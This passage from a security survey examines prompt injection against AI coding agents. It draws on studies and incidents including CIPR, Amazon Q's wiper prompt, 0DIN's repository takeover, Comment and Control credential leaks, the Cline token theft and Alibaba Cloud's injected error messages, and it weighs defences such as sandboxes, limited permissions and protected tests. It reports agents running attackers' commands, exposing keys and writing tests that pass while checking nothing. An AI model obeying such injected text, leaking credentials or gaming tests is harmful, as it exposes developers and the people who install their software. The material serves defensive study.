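| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Comparing the test-running and bug-fixing tasks is most informative because the attacker's code was in a test file in both. The agent usually had to execute that file when asked to run the tests. When fixing a bug, it read and edited files more selectively, so it was less likely to run the test file.

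Agents also gave fewer warnings when running tests. When the agent had read the altered file, it raised an alert in 11.3% of test runs and 35.7% of project installations. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the JavaScript project axios. During installation, the agent read a configuration file and warned the user about a suspicious command. When asked to run the tests, it read an altered test file, treated it as part of the test setup and ran it without a warning. However, the two tasks used different files, so the type of file may explain some of the gap.

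Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks. The warning often came after the code had run. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking configuration and test files before execution and using conventional software to stop the agent as soon as the agent raises an alert.

Some very short requests led to fewer thefts because the agent did less work. In one project, the agent ran six test commands after a detailed request, and one of them triggered the attacker's code. After a terse request for the same feature, it ran only two, and neither triggered the code. Running fewer tests is a poor defence, though, because ordinary mistakes are also more likely to go undiscovered.

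The tasks ranked in a similar order in further runs with GPT-5.5, a different agent, OpenCode, and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code was the most resistant. All the agents could act without asking for approval, so the rates may not apply to a developer who checks each command.

CIPR measures a different threat from the jqwik incident. In CIPR, code planted in a test file steals a secret when it runs, whether or not the model follows any instruction in the file. A person who ran the same tests by hand could lose the secret too. Under a strict definition, this is malicious code and not prompt injection, although how the agent interprets the file affects whether it runs the code or flags it.

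The benchmark also includes no attacks that weaken an assertion or make the agent write a test that accepts a flaw, so its 45.5% figure does not measure how often those attacks would succeed. The jqwik incident does not provide a rate either, since the evidence from it is one documented refusal and an unconfirmed claim of deletions.

### Tests written independently of the code

When the same agent writes both a function and its test, one misunderstanding can affect both. If the agent gets the shop's rounding rule wrong and rounds each item separately, its function will return 890 and its test will expect 890. Foojay's *The tests passed. The feature had never worked* (2026) warns that an AI assistant's tests, examples and documentation may all come from the process that wrote the feature. devmio's *AI-Assisted Testing Sounds Great Until Your Test Suite Starts Lying to You* (2026) describes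 another failure, in which AI-written tests pass but check nothing.

An independent test starts from the requirement. Someone who knows the shop's pricing rule calculates that ten items should cost 891 cents before looking at what the function returns. The test then fails if the agent misunderstood the rule or followed an attacker's version of it.

A second model can write the test if it does not see the attacker's text, a condition that also applies to a model that reviews code. It should receive the requirement from a source the attacker cannot edit and should not see the first model's code or explanation.

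The main drawback of independent tests is the time needed to state the requirement precisely and maintain the tests. They also check only what their author thought of. A test of the discount will not reveal that the agent has left out a security check elsewhere in the program.

### Protected test files

A project can stop an agent from deleting or weakening existing tests by making them read-only. It is safer for the build pipeline to ignore the agent's copies and run the approved tests from a place the agent cannot change. The settings that tell the runner which tests to include need the same protection, because excluding a test has the same effect as deleting it.

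Protecting tests slows legitimate changes. When the shop changes its rounding rule, the old test will fail on correct code until an authorised person updates it.

This defence covers only existing tests. An agent can still add a test that accepts a flaw, so somebody has to compare new tests with the requirement. An agent can also ignore a test failure, so the pipeline itself has to enforce the results.

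Protecting the files would not have kept jqwik's message out of an agent's context, because the message came from the library. A conventional program could read the runner's output and give the agent only the name of each test and whether it passed. This would remove most text that a library printed, but also error messages that help the agent find the cause of a failure. Passing on selected error messages would keep the agent more useful but let some untrusted text through again.

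### Deliberate faults

Mutation testing is another way to check a test suite. A tool deliberately introduces one small bug into a copy of the code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and runs the tests. At least one test should fail. The tool then undoes the change and tries another.

For the shop, the tool might remove the discount from the calculation, so that ten items cost 990 cents. The original test would fail because it expects 891, but the weakened test would still pass because 990 is more than zero, showing that it no longer checks the price. If the tests had previously caught 80 of 100 faults introduced by the tool and now caught only 40, that would be a reason to look for deleted or weakened tests.

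This is slow because the tool has to rerun tests for every fault. With 100 faults and a test suite that takes two minutes, a simple version needs more than three hours. Some changes also don't affect what the program does, so no test could detect them, and a person may have to identify them.

Mutation testing also cannot show whether a test's expected value is correct. Suppose the correct total is 891, but the function returns 890 and the agent's test expects 890. When the tool removes the discount, the function returns 990 and the test fails, so the tool counts the test as good. Only someone who knows the correct total can find the mistake.

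## Commands run on a developer's machine

A shell command takes effect as soon as the agent runs it, whereas a flaw in a program does harm only when the program runs, and a weakened test only when somebody relies on its result. The developer may have no diff to read first, and rejecting the agent's work afterwards does not undo the command.

The command normally runs with the permissions of the developer who started the agent. On a typical computer, those permissions cover every file in the developer's home folder, including saved passwords and access keys, and often the company's cloud services.

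### Success rates by goal

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an injection could make an agent run an attacker's commands. It tested two code editors with built-in agents, Cursor and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code, each with Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also tested Cursor in "Auto" mode, in which the editor chooses the model.

The attacker in this study can alter a rule file that developers download, but cannot access their computers. The researchers took five rule files from a popular online collection and paired each with a suitable public project. They then added to the file one of 314 attack instructions, which cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. Most of the instructions described an action in plain words and left the agent to work out the command. In the main tests, the developer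 always asked the agent to reorganise the code according to the rule file, and the agent could run commands without asking for approval.

These are the results for Cursor in Auto mode, averaged over the five projects. Some instructions count towards more than one goal.

| Attacker's goal | Instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain a first foothold in a system | 3 | 93.3% |
| Learn about the computer, its users and its network | 56 | 91.1% |
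| Destroy data or disrupt the system | 20 | 83.0% |
| Set up communication with the attacker | 17 | 80.0% |
| Gather files and other data | 20 | 77.0% |
| Run the attacker's code | 30 | 75.3% |
| Gain greater permissions | 38 | 71.5% |
| Steal passwords and keys | 39 | 68.2% |
| Avoid detection | 113 | 67.6% |
| Keep access for later | 37 | 62.7% |
| Send data out | 9 | 55.6% |

Commands that gather information about a computer may succeed so often because they resemble ordinary programming work. The highest and lowest rates in the table are less reliable than the others because they come from very few instructions. For example, two of the nine instructions to send data out succeeded on one project, and seven of nine succeeded on two others.

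Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that partly matched the expected one, even if the attack did not finish. When they checked a sample of 339 results by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole action. The rates in the table are therefore somewhat higher than the rates for completed attacks. They ran each test only once.

The editor mattered as much as the model. On one TypeScript project, attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time in Cursor's Auto mode. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the rate was 69.1% in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 73.9% in Cursor (the paper's text gives 76.8%) and 41.1% in Copilot. Gemini was more vulnerable than Claude in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot. Neither company publishes enough about its editor to explain the difference.

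The attacker's wording mattered even more. In a smaller test with 20 of the instructions, the number of successes ranged from 15 to 19 across different requests from the developer and from 0 to 19 across different framings of the attack. A low success rate can therefore mean that the testers wrote a weak attack. The models date from 2025, so these rates may not hold for newer ones.

The agent sometimes improved on the attacker's plan. When asked to find saved cloud credentials, Cursor searched the whole disk, then narrowed the search to users' home folders and listed the contents of a likely one. Someone writing ordinary malware has to anticipate how the victim's computer is arranged, but an agent can inspect the computer and adjust.

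### The Amazon Q incident

In July 2025, an attacker's prompt reached the public inside Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's official coding assistant extension for Visual Studio Code. The extension had been installed more than 964,000 times across all versions, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025).

The attacker obtained an access token for the extension's public GitHub repository. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, traced the theft to an automated build job that held the token. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token had inappropriate permissions, and the attacker used it to add malicious code to the repository. Amazon's release process then included that code automatically.

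Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* dates these steps from public GitHub records. The attacker added the prompt on 13 July and altered a packaging script so that the next release would include it. Amazon published that release, version 1.84.0, on 17 July. Amazon removed the attacker's change late on 18 July and released a clean version a few hours later, about 31 hours after version 1.84.0.

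In the prompt, the attacker told Q to delete the files in the user's home directory, then the user's resources on Amazon's cloud, such as servers, stored data and user accounts. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the first report of the incident, said that the attacker wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and that the risk to users appeared low.

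AWS inspected the code and concluded that a syntax error had stopped it from running. The attacker claimed to have broken the code on purpose. Amazon said it had "confirmed that no customer resources were impacted", in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant*.

Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, objected that Amazon could not know this, because the prompt told Q to record its deletions only on the customer's computer. Quinn wrote before AWS explained the syntax error. If every copy contained the same error, Amazon would not need to examine any customer's machine to confirm that the code failed. However, The Stack reports that the faulty prompt could be seen executing on customers' computers, which is hard to reconcile with AWS's account. None of these reports names a customer who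 lost data.

Quinn also complained that Amazon withdrew the version without telling its users. The records support this, since AWS published its bulletin on the evening of 23 July, several hours after the press report and four days after the clean release.

This attacker's goal has no close counterpart in a chatbot that only answers questions. An injection can make the chatbot's answers useless, but it cannot delete the user's files. The nearest equivalent is advice that persuades the user to delete them, which the user can decline to follow.

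### The 0DIN demonstration

In June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems, showed how an attacker could take over a computer through an ordinary-looking project. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a developer who finds an unfamiliar repository on GitHub and asks Claude Code to get it running.

Claude Code read the setup notes, installed the required packages and tried to use the program. The program stopped with an error message that named a setup command to run first, and Claude Code ran it. The setup script then fetched another command from a source outside the repository and ran it. That command opened a remote shell, which let the attacker run commands on the developer's computer. The developer saw only a message that the environment was ready.

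The attacker could now read the keys and other secrets available to the developer's account, and could install something to keep access after the connection closed. Hall and Engelbrecht point out that a link to such a repository could appear in a job advertisement or a tutorial. The attacker could also change the final command at any time without touching the repository.

Hall and Engelbrecht go too far in arguing that, because the repository contained no malicious code, no scanner or human reviewer would catch the attack. The repository lacked the final command but included the script that fetched and ran it, and a careful reviewer could have asked why a setup step executes text from somewhere else. They also report no success rate for the demonstration, so it is unclear how often Claude Code would behave this way.

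### Whether these attacks are prompt injection

Hall and Engelbrecht call their attack indirect prompt injection, although running a stranger's software was dangerous long before coding agents existed. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* describes prompts hidden in the repository but also reports that the repository contains no malicious instructions.

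The label partly fits because the attacker wrote the setup notes and the error message, and the model followed both. But the developer had asked Claude Code to get the project running, which normally means following its setup notes. A programmer who followed the same notes by hand would also have lost control of the computer. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data might have run the command, because the task called for it. The attack is therefore mainly an example of the older danger of running untrusted software, and better resistance to injection would not be enough to stop it.

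The attacks Liu and colleagues tested are much clearer cases of injection. The developer asked for better-organised code, and the agent searched the computer for passwords because of an instruction in a rule file. A programmer who read that instruction in a style guide would have no reason to follow it.

The Amazon Q incident is harder to classify. The altered extension was meant to start Q and give it the attacker's prompt as if it were a user's request. The user did not type the prompt, and Q would not have come across it in a document, so neither "direct" nor "indirect" fits well. If AWS is right about the syntax error, the prompt never reached the model. The attacker could have deleted the files with ordinary code, because the extension already ran on users' computers. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that AI was only "the bait" and that poor handling of credentials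 was the real problem.

That account of how the attacker got in is fair, but it omits what the agent would have done next. One paragraph of English would have been enough to make Q find each user's cloud accounts and work out how to delete their contents. A scanner that looks for deletion code might have missed that paragraph, as it might have missed jqwik's hidden message.

In the 0DIN case, the agent mattered mainly because it replaced a person who might have hesitated. A programmer may look up an unknown project before installing it, or stop when its setup fails. Claude Code tried to fix the failure. Randall Degges of the security company Snyk similarly says in *AI coding tools exploded in 2025* (Lazzaro, 2025) that agents install packages on their own and so expose users to more malicious ones. But Hall and Engelbrecht did not compare Claude Code with human programmers, so the size of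 the added risk is unknown.

### Approval before a command runs

Many agents can ask the developer to approve each command. Approval could have stopped some of the attacks that Liu and colleagues tested, since a developer who had asked for tidier code might question a command to create a new user account. It would have helped less in the 0DIN case, where the developer would have seen an ordinary setup command.

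Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script and anything that script fetches. This would help the developer judge the command, but it would be hard to do reliably because a script's author can change what the script fetches between the check and the run.

Approval also depends on the software requesting it every time it should. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges injection problems in which file search and display commands could run without confirmation. A 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773, let injected text turn off command approval altogether. The settings that control approval should therefore be stored where the agent cannot change them.

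### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment in which a program can use only certain files and system functions. The operating system or other conventional software enforces the limits, so they hold even when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

Suppose a sandbox lets an agent change files only inside the project folder. A prompt like the one in Amazon Q could then delete the project but not the developer's photographs or other work. If the sandbox also prevents the agent from reading outside the folder, an attacker who gains a remote shell in the sandbox cannot open passwords saved elsewhere on the computer. The attacker can still read the project's source code, any keys stored with it, and any secrets the developer passed into the sandbox so that the program could run.

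Sandboxes also differ in how much of the agent they cover. Apache Magpie, an open-source project with instructions for setting up coding agents safely, combines permission rules with an operating-system sandbox. The sandbox covers shell commands for the agent Pi and the whole agent for Goose. A sandbox that covers only shell commands may not restrict the agent's built-in file-editing tools, so those tools need their own rules.

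The main drawback is that programming often requires access beyond one folder. An agent may need to install a compiler, start a database or use a library stored elsewhere. Each exception makes the agent more useful, but it also lets a successful attacker do more on the machine.

### Limited permissions

A sandbox protects the developer's computer, but an agent with a key to a cloud service can still do damage on that service. The developer therefore also has to limit which accounts and keys the agent can use and what each one allows.

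In the Lobsters forum discussion *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, one programmer describes keeping Claude in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The container holds only read-only keys, none of which work on the systems customers use. Claude also cannot send its commits to the shared repository.

With this arrangement, a prompt like the one in Amazon Q could not delete a company's live servers, even if the model followed it completely. The agent could still read any data its keys give it access to, so a read-only key to a database of real patients would remain a serious risk, and test data with invented patients would be safer. The programmer also has to do some work by hand, such as publishing the agent's commits.

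A reader of LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, suggests either constraining a model's output or removing dangerous actions from the software around it. For instance, an agent that only explains a program does not need permission to delete anything.

The same principle would have helped Amazon before the altered extension reached anyone. After the incident, AWS (2025) advised customers to review the write permissions they give its build service and revoke any that are not absolutely necessary. If the stolen token had given read-only access to the repository, the attacker could not have used it to add the prompt.

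### Network restrictions

A network restriction controls which outside computers an agent's commands can contact. The strictest version allows no connections, and a more practical one allows connections only to computers on an approved list.

Network restrictions could have interrupted the 0DIN attack when the setup script fetched the attacker's command or when the remote shell connected to the attacker's computer. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* notes that a company with very tightly controlled network access could catch the attack, but that most developers do not work under such controls.

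Blocking connections also prevents an agent from sending stolen passwords to an unapproved server. It doesn't protect files from deletion, because a destructive command needs no connection. If the developer needs access to Amazon's cloud, the approved list has to include it. An injected instruction to delete cloud resources could then use the same connection, and only limits on the cloud account would help.

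Data can also leak through approved services, as it did through Microsoft Teams in EchoLeak. A coding agent usually needs access to a package registry and a code-hosting site, and an attacker may have an account on either. If the agent can publish to these sites as well as download from them, the network restriction may not stop a leak. Separating the two permissions helps, but it adds work when the developer wants to publish something.

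### Code that leaves the sandbox

All these controls apply while the agent is working, but the code it writes usually goes somewhere else afterwards. In *Living Dangerously with Claude*, a Hacker News discussion of sandboxed agents, one commenter objects that a sandbox around the agent is not enough, because a hijacked agent's code may end up in a public repository or on a server. Liu and colleagues also found that restricting the terminal alone was insufficient, because an agent can do harm through the code it writes.

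An agent whose sandbox confines it to a project folder could still put a backdoor in the project. If the developer then runs the program outside the sandbox, the backdoor has all the permissions that the sandbox withheld from the agent. The developer can test the program inside the sandbox, but eventually has to release it to users. Someone therefore has to review the code before it leaves the sandbox, which involves the same difficulties as reviewing an agent's pull requests.

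### Recovery

A developer can recover deleted files from a backup that the agent could not reach. The agent may delete copies on the same disk, or in a cloud account it can control, along with the originals.

Recovery from a remote shell is harder, because the developer does not know what the attacker did with it. Deleting the malicious repository does not remove a backdoor installed elsewhere. The developer also has to replace every password and key the account could read. Reinstalling the system is often safer than searching for everything the attacker may have left behind.

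A container makes this easier. If the attacker never got beyond it, the developer can delete the container and create a new one from a clean copy. The developer still needs to replace any keys that were in the old container and check any code the agent wrote there.

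## Credentials taken from build pipelines

The attack on Amazon Q began when someone stole a token from an automated build job. A token is a string of characters that a program uses instead of a password. Some projects now run a coding agent inside build jobs and let it read messages from strangers, so an attacker may be able to get a token by writing to the agent.

People also try to extract secrets from chatbots, as Kevin Liu did when he asked Bing Chat for its instructions. Unlike a system prompt, which is only information, a credential from a build pipeline lets its holder act, and often lets them change software that other people install.

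Malicious add-ons for agents are often designed to steal data. Ox Security examined agent skills, which are packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 44% of the skills the company flagged as suspicious contained instructions to send data out. This figure does not measure how common such instructions are among all skills.

### Why an outsider can reach the credentials

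GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for running a project's automated jobs. A maintainer writes a workflow, a file that lists the jobs and the events that start them. When one of those events occurs, GitHub starts a temporary computer and gives the job whatever credentials the maintainer has assigned to it. These differ in what a thief could do with them:

- A model key pays for the agent's use of a language model. A thief can run up charges on the owner's account.
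- A GitHub token lets the agent read the project and post comments. If it also has permission to write to the repository, a thief can change the code.
- A publishing token lets a release job upload new versions to a registry. A thief can send software to everyone who installs or updates the package.

An agent that answers issues or reviews pull requests has to read what outsiders write, and the workflow that runs it can start as soon as they post, before a maintainer has seen the text.

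By default, GitHub withholds secrets when a pull request comes from a fork, which is an outsider's own copy of the project. However, OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* points out that most agent integrations need secrets, so they use another trigger that supplies them. Attackers can also inject prompts through issues and comments.

### Comment and Control

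In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan showed that three widely used agents would reveal their credentials in this setting. He worked on two of them with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. *Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026) names the attack after "command and control", the channel through which attackers direct hijacked computers. The attack used GitHub as this channel, so the attacker needed no separate server.

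| Agent | Entry point | Credentials exposed | Where they appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Anthropic model key and a GitHub token | A comment on the pull request, and the job's log |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title of an issue and comments on it | Gemini model key | A public comment on the issue |
| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials, including two GitHub tokens | A file in Copilot's pull request |

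Claude was supposed to check proposed code for security problems. It followed the instructions in the title, ran commands that listed the build job's credentials, and reported the output as a security finding. A maintainer would have been less likely to notice the copy in the job's log, because few people read those logs.

As in the Trail of Bits demonstration, the attack on Copilot depended on a maintainer assigning the issue to the agent. Outside the model, GitHub had also filtered credentials out of the environment where the agent's commands ran, scanned the agent's commits for secrets, and restricted its network connections. None of these protections stopped the theft. The agent submits its work to GitHub, so the network restriction had to allow connections there, and the attack used that route to send out the credentials.

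External communication, one part of the lethal trifecta, is especially hard to remove here because an agent that reviews public pull requests has to post text where strangers can read it.

Anthropic rated the flaw critical (9.4 out of 10) and paid Guan $100. It said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", blocked the command he had used and added security advice to the documentation. Guan objected that other commands give the same result, so a list of forbidden commands will always be incomplete. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the report, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the case after Guan used the agent's own code to show that the filter was supposed to prevent the problem. GitHub then paid $500, called the exposure an "architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions.

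These were demonstrations. Guan gives no success rates and names no project that lost credentials this way. The number of exposed projects is also unclear, because exposure depended on which triggers and secrets each maintainer had chosen.

Guan argues that the attack differs from classic indirect injection because the attacker does not have to wait for a victim to use the model. He is right about the timing, since someone who opens a pull request, unlike EchoLeak's attacker, can start the agent immediately and try again if the first attempt fails. But the attack is still indirect injection, because the model reads the text on someone else's behalf.

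### From an issue title to Cline's publishing tokens

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers use in a code editor or from the command line. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted and answered new issues on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger this workflow, and Claude could run shell commands.

The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger later that month. His account, *Clinejection*, explains that the job itself held little worth stealing. Its GitHub token could not change the code, and the only other secret the job could reach directly was the key for paid access to Claude.

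However, the issue-sorting job shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. A cache stores files, such as downloaded packages, so that later jobs can reuse them and finish sooner. An attacker who could run code in the issue-sorting job could replace some of those files. The publishing workflow would then load and run the replacements with access to the tokens Cline used to publish to the Visual Studio Code Marketplace, Open VSX (another store for editor extensions) and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

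Cline had separate workflows for its nightly and regular versions, but the nightly tokens could publish either. The two extension stores tie a token to the publisher, and the same publisher owned both versions. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline published both versions under the same package.

Khan tested only the beginning of this route. Later events supply evidence for some of the other steps.

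| Step | Khan's evidence | Evidence of a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| An issue title makes Claude run a stranger's code | Claude did so in every attempt on a copy of the repository | Khan considered this the most obvious way in but could not confirm it |
| That code replaces files in the shared cache | Cline's settings allowed it, and the technique had worked for Khan elsewhere | Release jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February, leaving a trace typical of Khan's own public tool |
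| The release job runs the files and exposes its tokens | The workflow loaded cached packages and held the tokens | An anonymous correspondent claimed on 10 February to have working tokens |
| The attacker publishes an altered version | Not attempted | Someone published version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool on 17 February |

In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) confirms that the unauthorised publisher used a compromised npm token and presents the injection as the underlying cause. A newsletter article, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, claims that the attacker found Khan's test before Khan published his findings and used the same injection against Cline. That would fit the dates, but neither Khan nor Rizwan establishes it.

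### How the stolen token stayed valid

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. He got no useful reply and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

Cline replaced the tokens for the two extension stores but deleted the wrong npm token. Staff then checked npm's management page, which listed no active tokens because it did not display the exposed one. On 11 February Cline told Khan that it had revoked all the old tokens. Somebody used the exposed npm token six days later, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time.

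Version 2.3.0 contained the same program as the previous release, plus an instruction to install OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reports that the company's monitoring system flagged the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after publication. Cline published a clean version about eight hours after the attack, then deprecated 2.3.0 and revoked the right token.

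Likhith puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. The title of the Lobsters discussion about Cline describes these as 4,000 developer machines, but one machine can download a package more than once, and automated jobs download packages too.

Rizwan says no malicious code reached anyone, since OpenClaw is a legitimate project. Plate (2026), in *Supply chain attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, also considers the overall impact low. But the same token would have let its holder publish a version that stole passwords, which would have been much more harmful. People who installed 2.3.0 also received an agent they had not chosen, which is a loss of integrity even if the agent is safe.

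The victims did not open the issue, use the issue-sorting agent or read its answers, and some may have installed the package weeks after an attacker first got into Cline's jobs. Someone watching only the conversation on the issue page would not have seen the altered cache or the later release.

Cline compared every npm package from the original exposure period, file by file, with its source code, and traced each extension release to an authorised workflow run. It found no other unauthorised versions.

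### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

A stranger's text can reach an agent with credentials through a tool's response as well as through public issues. In December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing provider, was sending instructions to AI agents through tool responses.

The developer, who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX, had been using an agent with the company's official command-line tool for about an hour. Some ordinary requests about servers, databases and bills then returned errors that contained a long passage of English. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents With Requests for Sensitive Local Data* (2026), the passage asked the agent to send:

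- the computer's login name, public internet address and the email address used for code commits
- the agent's name and model
- the address of the project's repository
- the agent's task, operating instructions, limits and available tools

The reported list includes no passwords or access keys, so this was not an attempt to steal credentials. Part of the aim was to extract the system's instructions, a familiar goal of attacks on chatbots, but here the agent had to collect the information and submit it to an address.

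Alibaba Cloud acknowledged on 2 December that it had sent the text. It said that frequent requests from an AI agent had triggered a security policy, which blocked them and returned a prompt for details of the environment where the task was running. The company wanted to distinguish abuse from normal use and said it would use the information only for security. It promised that in future it would act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use and would stop writing such countermeasures as prompts.

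Before that statement, the developer tried to rule out tampering on his own computer. He repeated the requests with a separate program and found that the connection had a valid certificate for the company's service. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？* that the text appeared even with a different program if the request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. When he changed the version number in that string, the text disappeared. He ran these checks only on his own machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but the company's admission confirms where the text came from.

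It is unclear why the text appeared. Alibaba Cloud blamed a high rate of requests, but the developer could trigger the response with a single request. His earlier hour of heavy use may have marked his account or connection.

The developer sent none of the information. The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had complied, and the company has not said whether it received any data.

Alibaba Cloud already had a less intrusive way to recognise some agents. Its documentation for *AI Mode* describes a setting that makes the command-line tool label each request as coming from an AI agent. A determined abuser could leave the setting off, but Alibaba Cloud can identify agents that use it without asking the model for anything, including its instructions.

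Error messages are a promising place for an injection because an agent has to read them to find out what went wrong. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same malicious text in three places. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attack succeeded 8.9% of the time when the text was in a debugging file, 35.6% when it was in a program's log, and 93.3% when it came back as an error response to the agent's own action. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%.

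That comparison used a simple research agent. In further tests, Codex and Claude Code resisted several attacks that openly requested security-sensitive actions, but overall, attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time against Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code. Alibaba Cloud's text openly requested personal details, so these results do not show how often agents would have obeyed it. General warnings in the prompt gave little protection. Explicit prohibitions worked better but also made the agents refuse legitimate work.

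### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Build jobs need the same permission limits as agents on a developer's machine. Guan recommends listing the tools, secrets and network connections an agent may use and refusing everything else.

The Cline case shows why the limits have to be checked at the registry as well as in the workflow. Cline told Khan that its regular release process required a maintainer's approval. That did not protect users, because anyone with the npm token could upload a package without going through that process. Khan advises publishing nightly versions as a separate package, under a separate publisher, with a token that works only for that package. Someone who stole that token could then reach only the people who test nightly versions. The maintainers would have another account to manage, and testers would have to install a different package.

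A credential can also be limited in time. With OpenID Connect, a standard for proving identity between services, a release job requests a new credential from the registry each time it runs. The registry confirms with GitHub which workflow sent the request, then issues a credential that soon expires. Nobody has to store a permanent token, so an attacker who breaks into the job cannot steal one and use it to publish two weeks later.

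Cline now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing. This method gives little protection while an old token still works. Plate reports that Cline had already set up trusted publishing and that the attacker apparently got around it with a long-lived token.

Short-lived credentials do not help if the attacker's code runs inside the release job, because the code could request a fresh credential and publish immediately. Cline's npm packages now carry a signed record of the source commit and workflow run that produced them, but the record for a package published this way would name the genuine workflow.

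When a long-lived credential leaks, its owner has to confirm that it no longer works. Cline now tests this directly instead of relying on a management page.

### Separate jobs for reading and publishing

The more reliable protection is to keep strangers' text, and any code it causes to run, away from the job that publishes. Cline's issue-sorting and release jobs ran separately and held different credentials, but the shared cache connected them. Cline has since removed caching from every workflow that handles publishing credentials. Its releases take longer because each job has to download its packages again. Khan considers a few extra minutes acceptable for a release build.

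Cline also removed the issue-sorting agent and says any replacement will be read-only and have no shell. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

A project that still wants help with its issues could have a model read each one and answer only "bug", "feature" or "question". The model would have no tools. A conventional program would hold the model key and the GitHub token, check that the answer was one of the three words, and apply the label. An attacker could still get a bug report labeled as a question, but the model could not reveal the key or the token because it would never receive them.

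Under this arrangement, the agent cannot write a helpful reply or run the code to reproduce a bug, which were much of its appeal. A maintainer who wants those features could run the agent on a temporary machine with no publishing credentials and no storage shared with other jobs, then read its reply before posting it, though this takes some of the time the agent was meant to save.

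## How often injections succeed in different settings

Demonstrations like Guan's attacks on build pipelines show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. Researchers measure that with an attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. The rate depends heavily on what they count as an attempt and as a success.

### The Gray Swan competition

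The security company Gray Swan ran a public indirect prompt injection competition with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

The 41 scenarios covered three kinds of agent. Tool-use agents worked with services such as online shops, medical systems and home automation. Coding agents edited files and ran commands in software projects. Computer-use agents looked at screenshots and controlled a mouse and keyboard. In every scenario, the user asked for something innocent and the attacker controlled one piece of the material the agent read. In one, the attacker used a marketing email to try to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss the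 deadline. With a coding agent asked to fix a bug, the attacker might try to make it insert a backdoor instead.

A successful attack usually had to pass two judges. One was a conventional program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. The other scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the answer hid the attack from the user. Each score had to exceed 7. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, seven used only the check on actions, and two used only the check on the answer.

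| Setting | Scenarios | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | 4.82% | 4.68% to 4.96% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% | 2.96% to 3.31% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% | 2.41% to 2.62% |

The agents took harmful actions more often than these rates suggest, because an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer did not reveal it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but the attack success rate was 8.5%. An attacker who wants to delete files may not care whether the user finds out afterward. However, the concealment judge received only the final answer, so a coding attack could count as hidden even when the backdoor was visible in the diff.

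### How far the settings can be compared

Dziemian and colleagues tentatively suggest that injections succeeded least often in coding because they built those scenarios from records of real coding agents. Those records may resemble the material developers use in safety training, which would make the models better prepared for the coding scenarios.

Uneven effort could also explain some of the difference. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. If those people preferred the tool-use scenarios, the tool-use rate would rise even if the agents there were no weaker. Participants could also see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted only about a quarter of their attempts, but the success rate is calculated over all attempts, so a setting in which people experimented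 more would look safer. The confidence intervals are narrow because there were so many attempts, and they do not account for these differences in how people took part.

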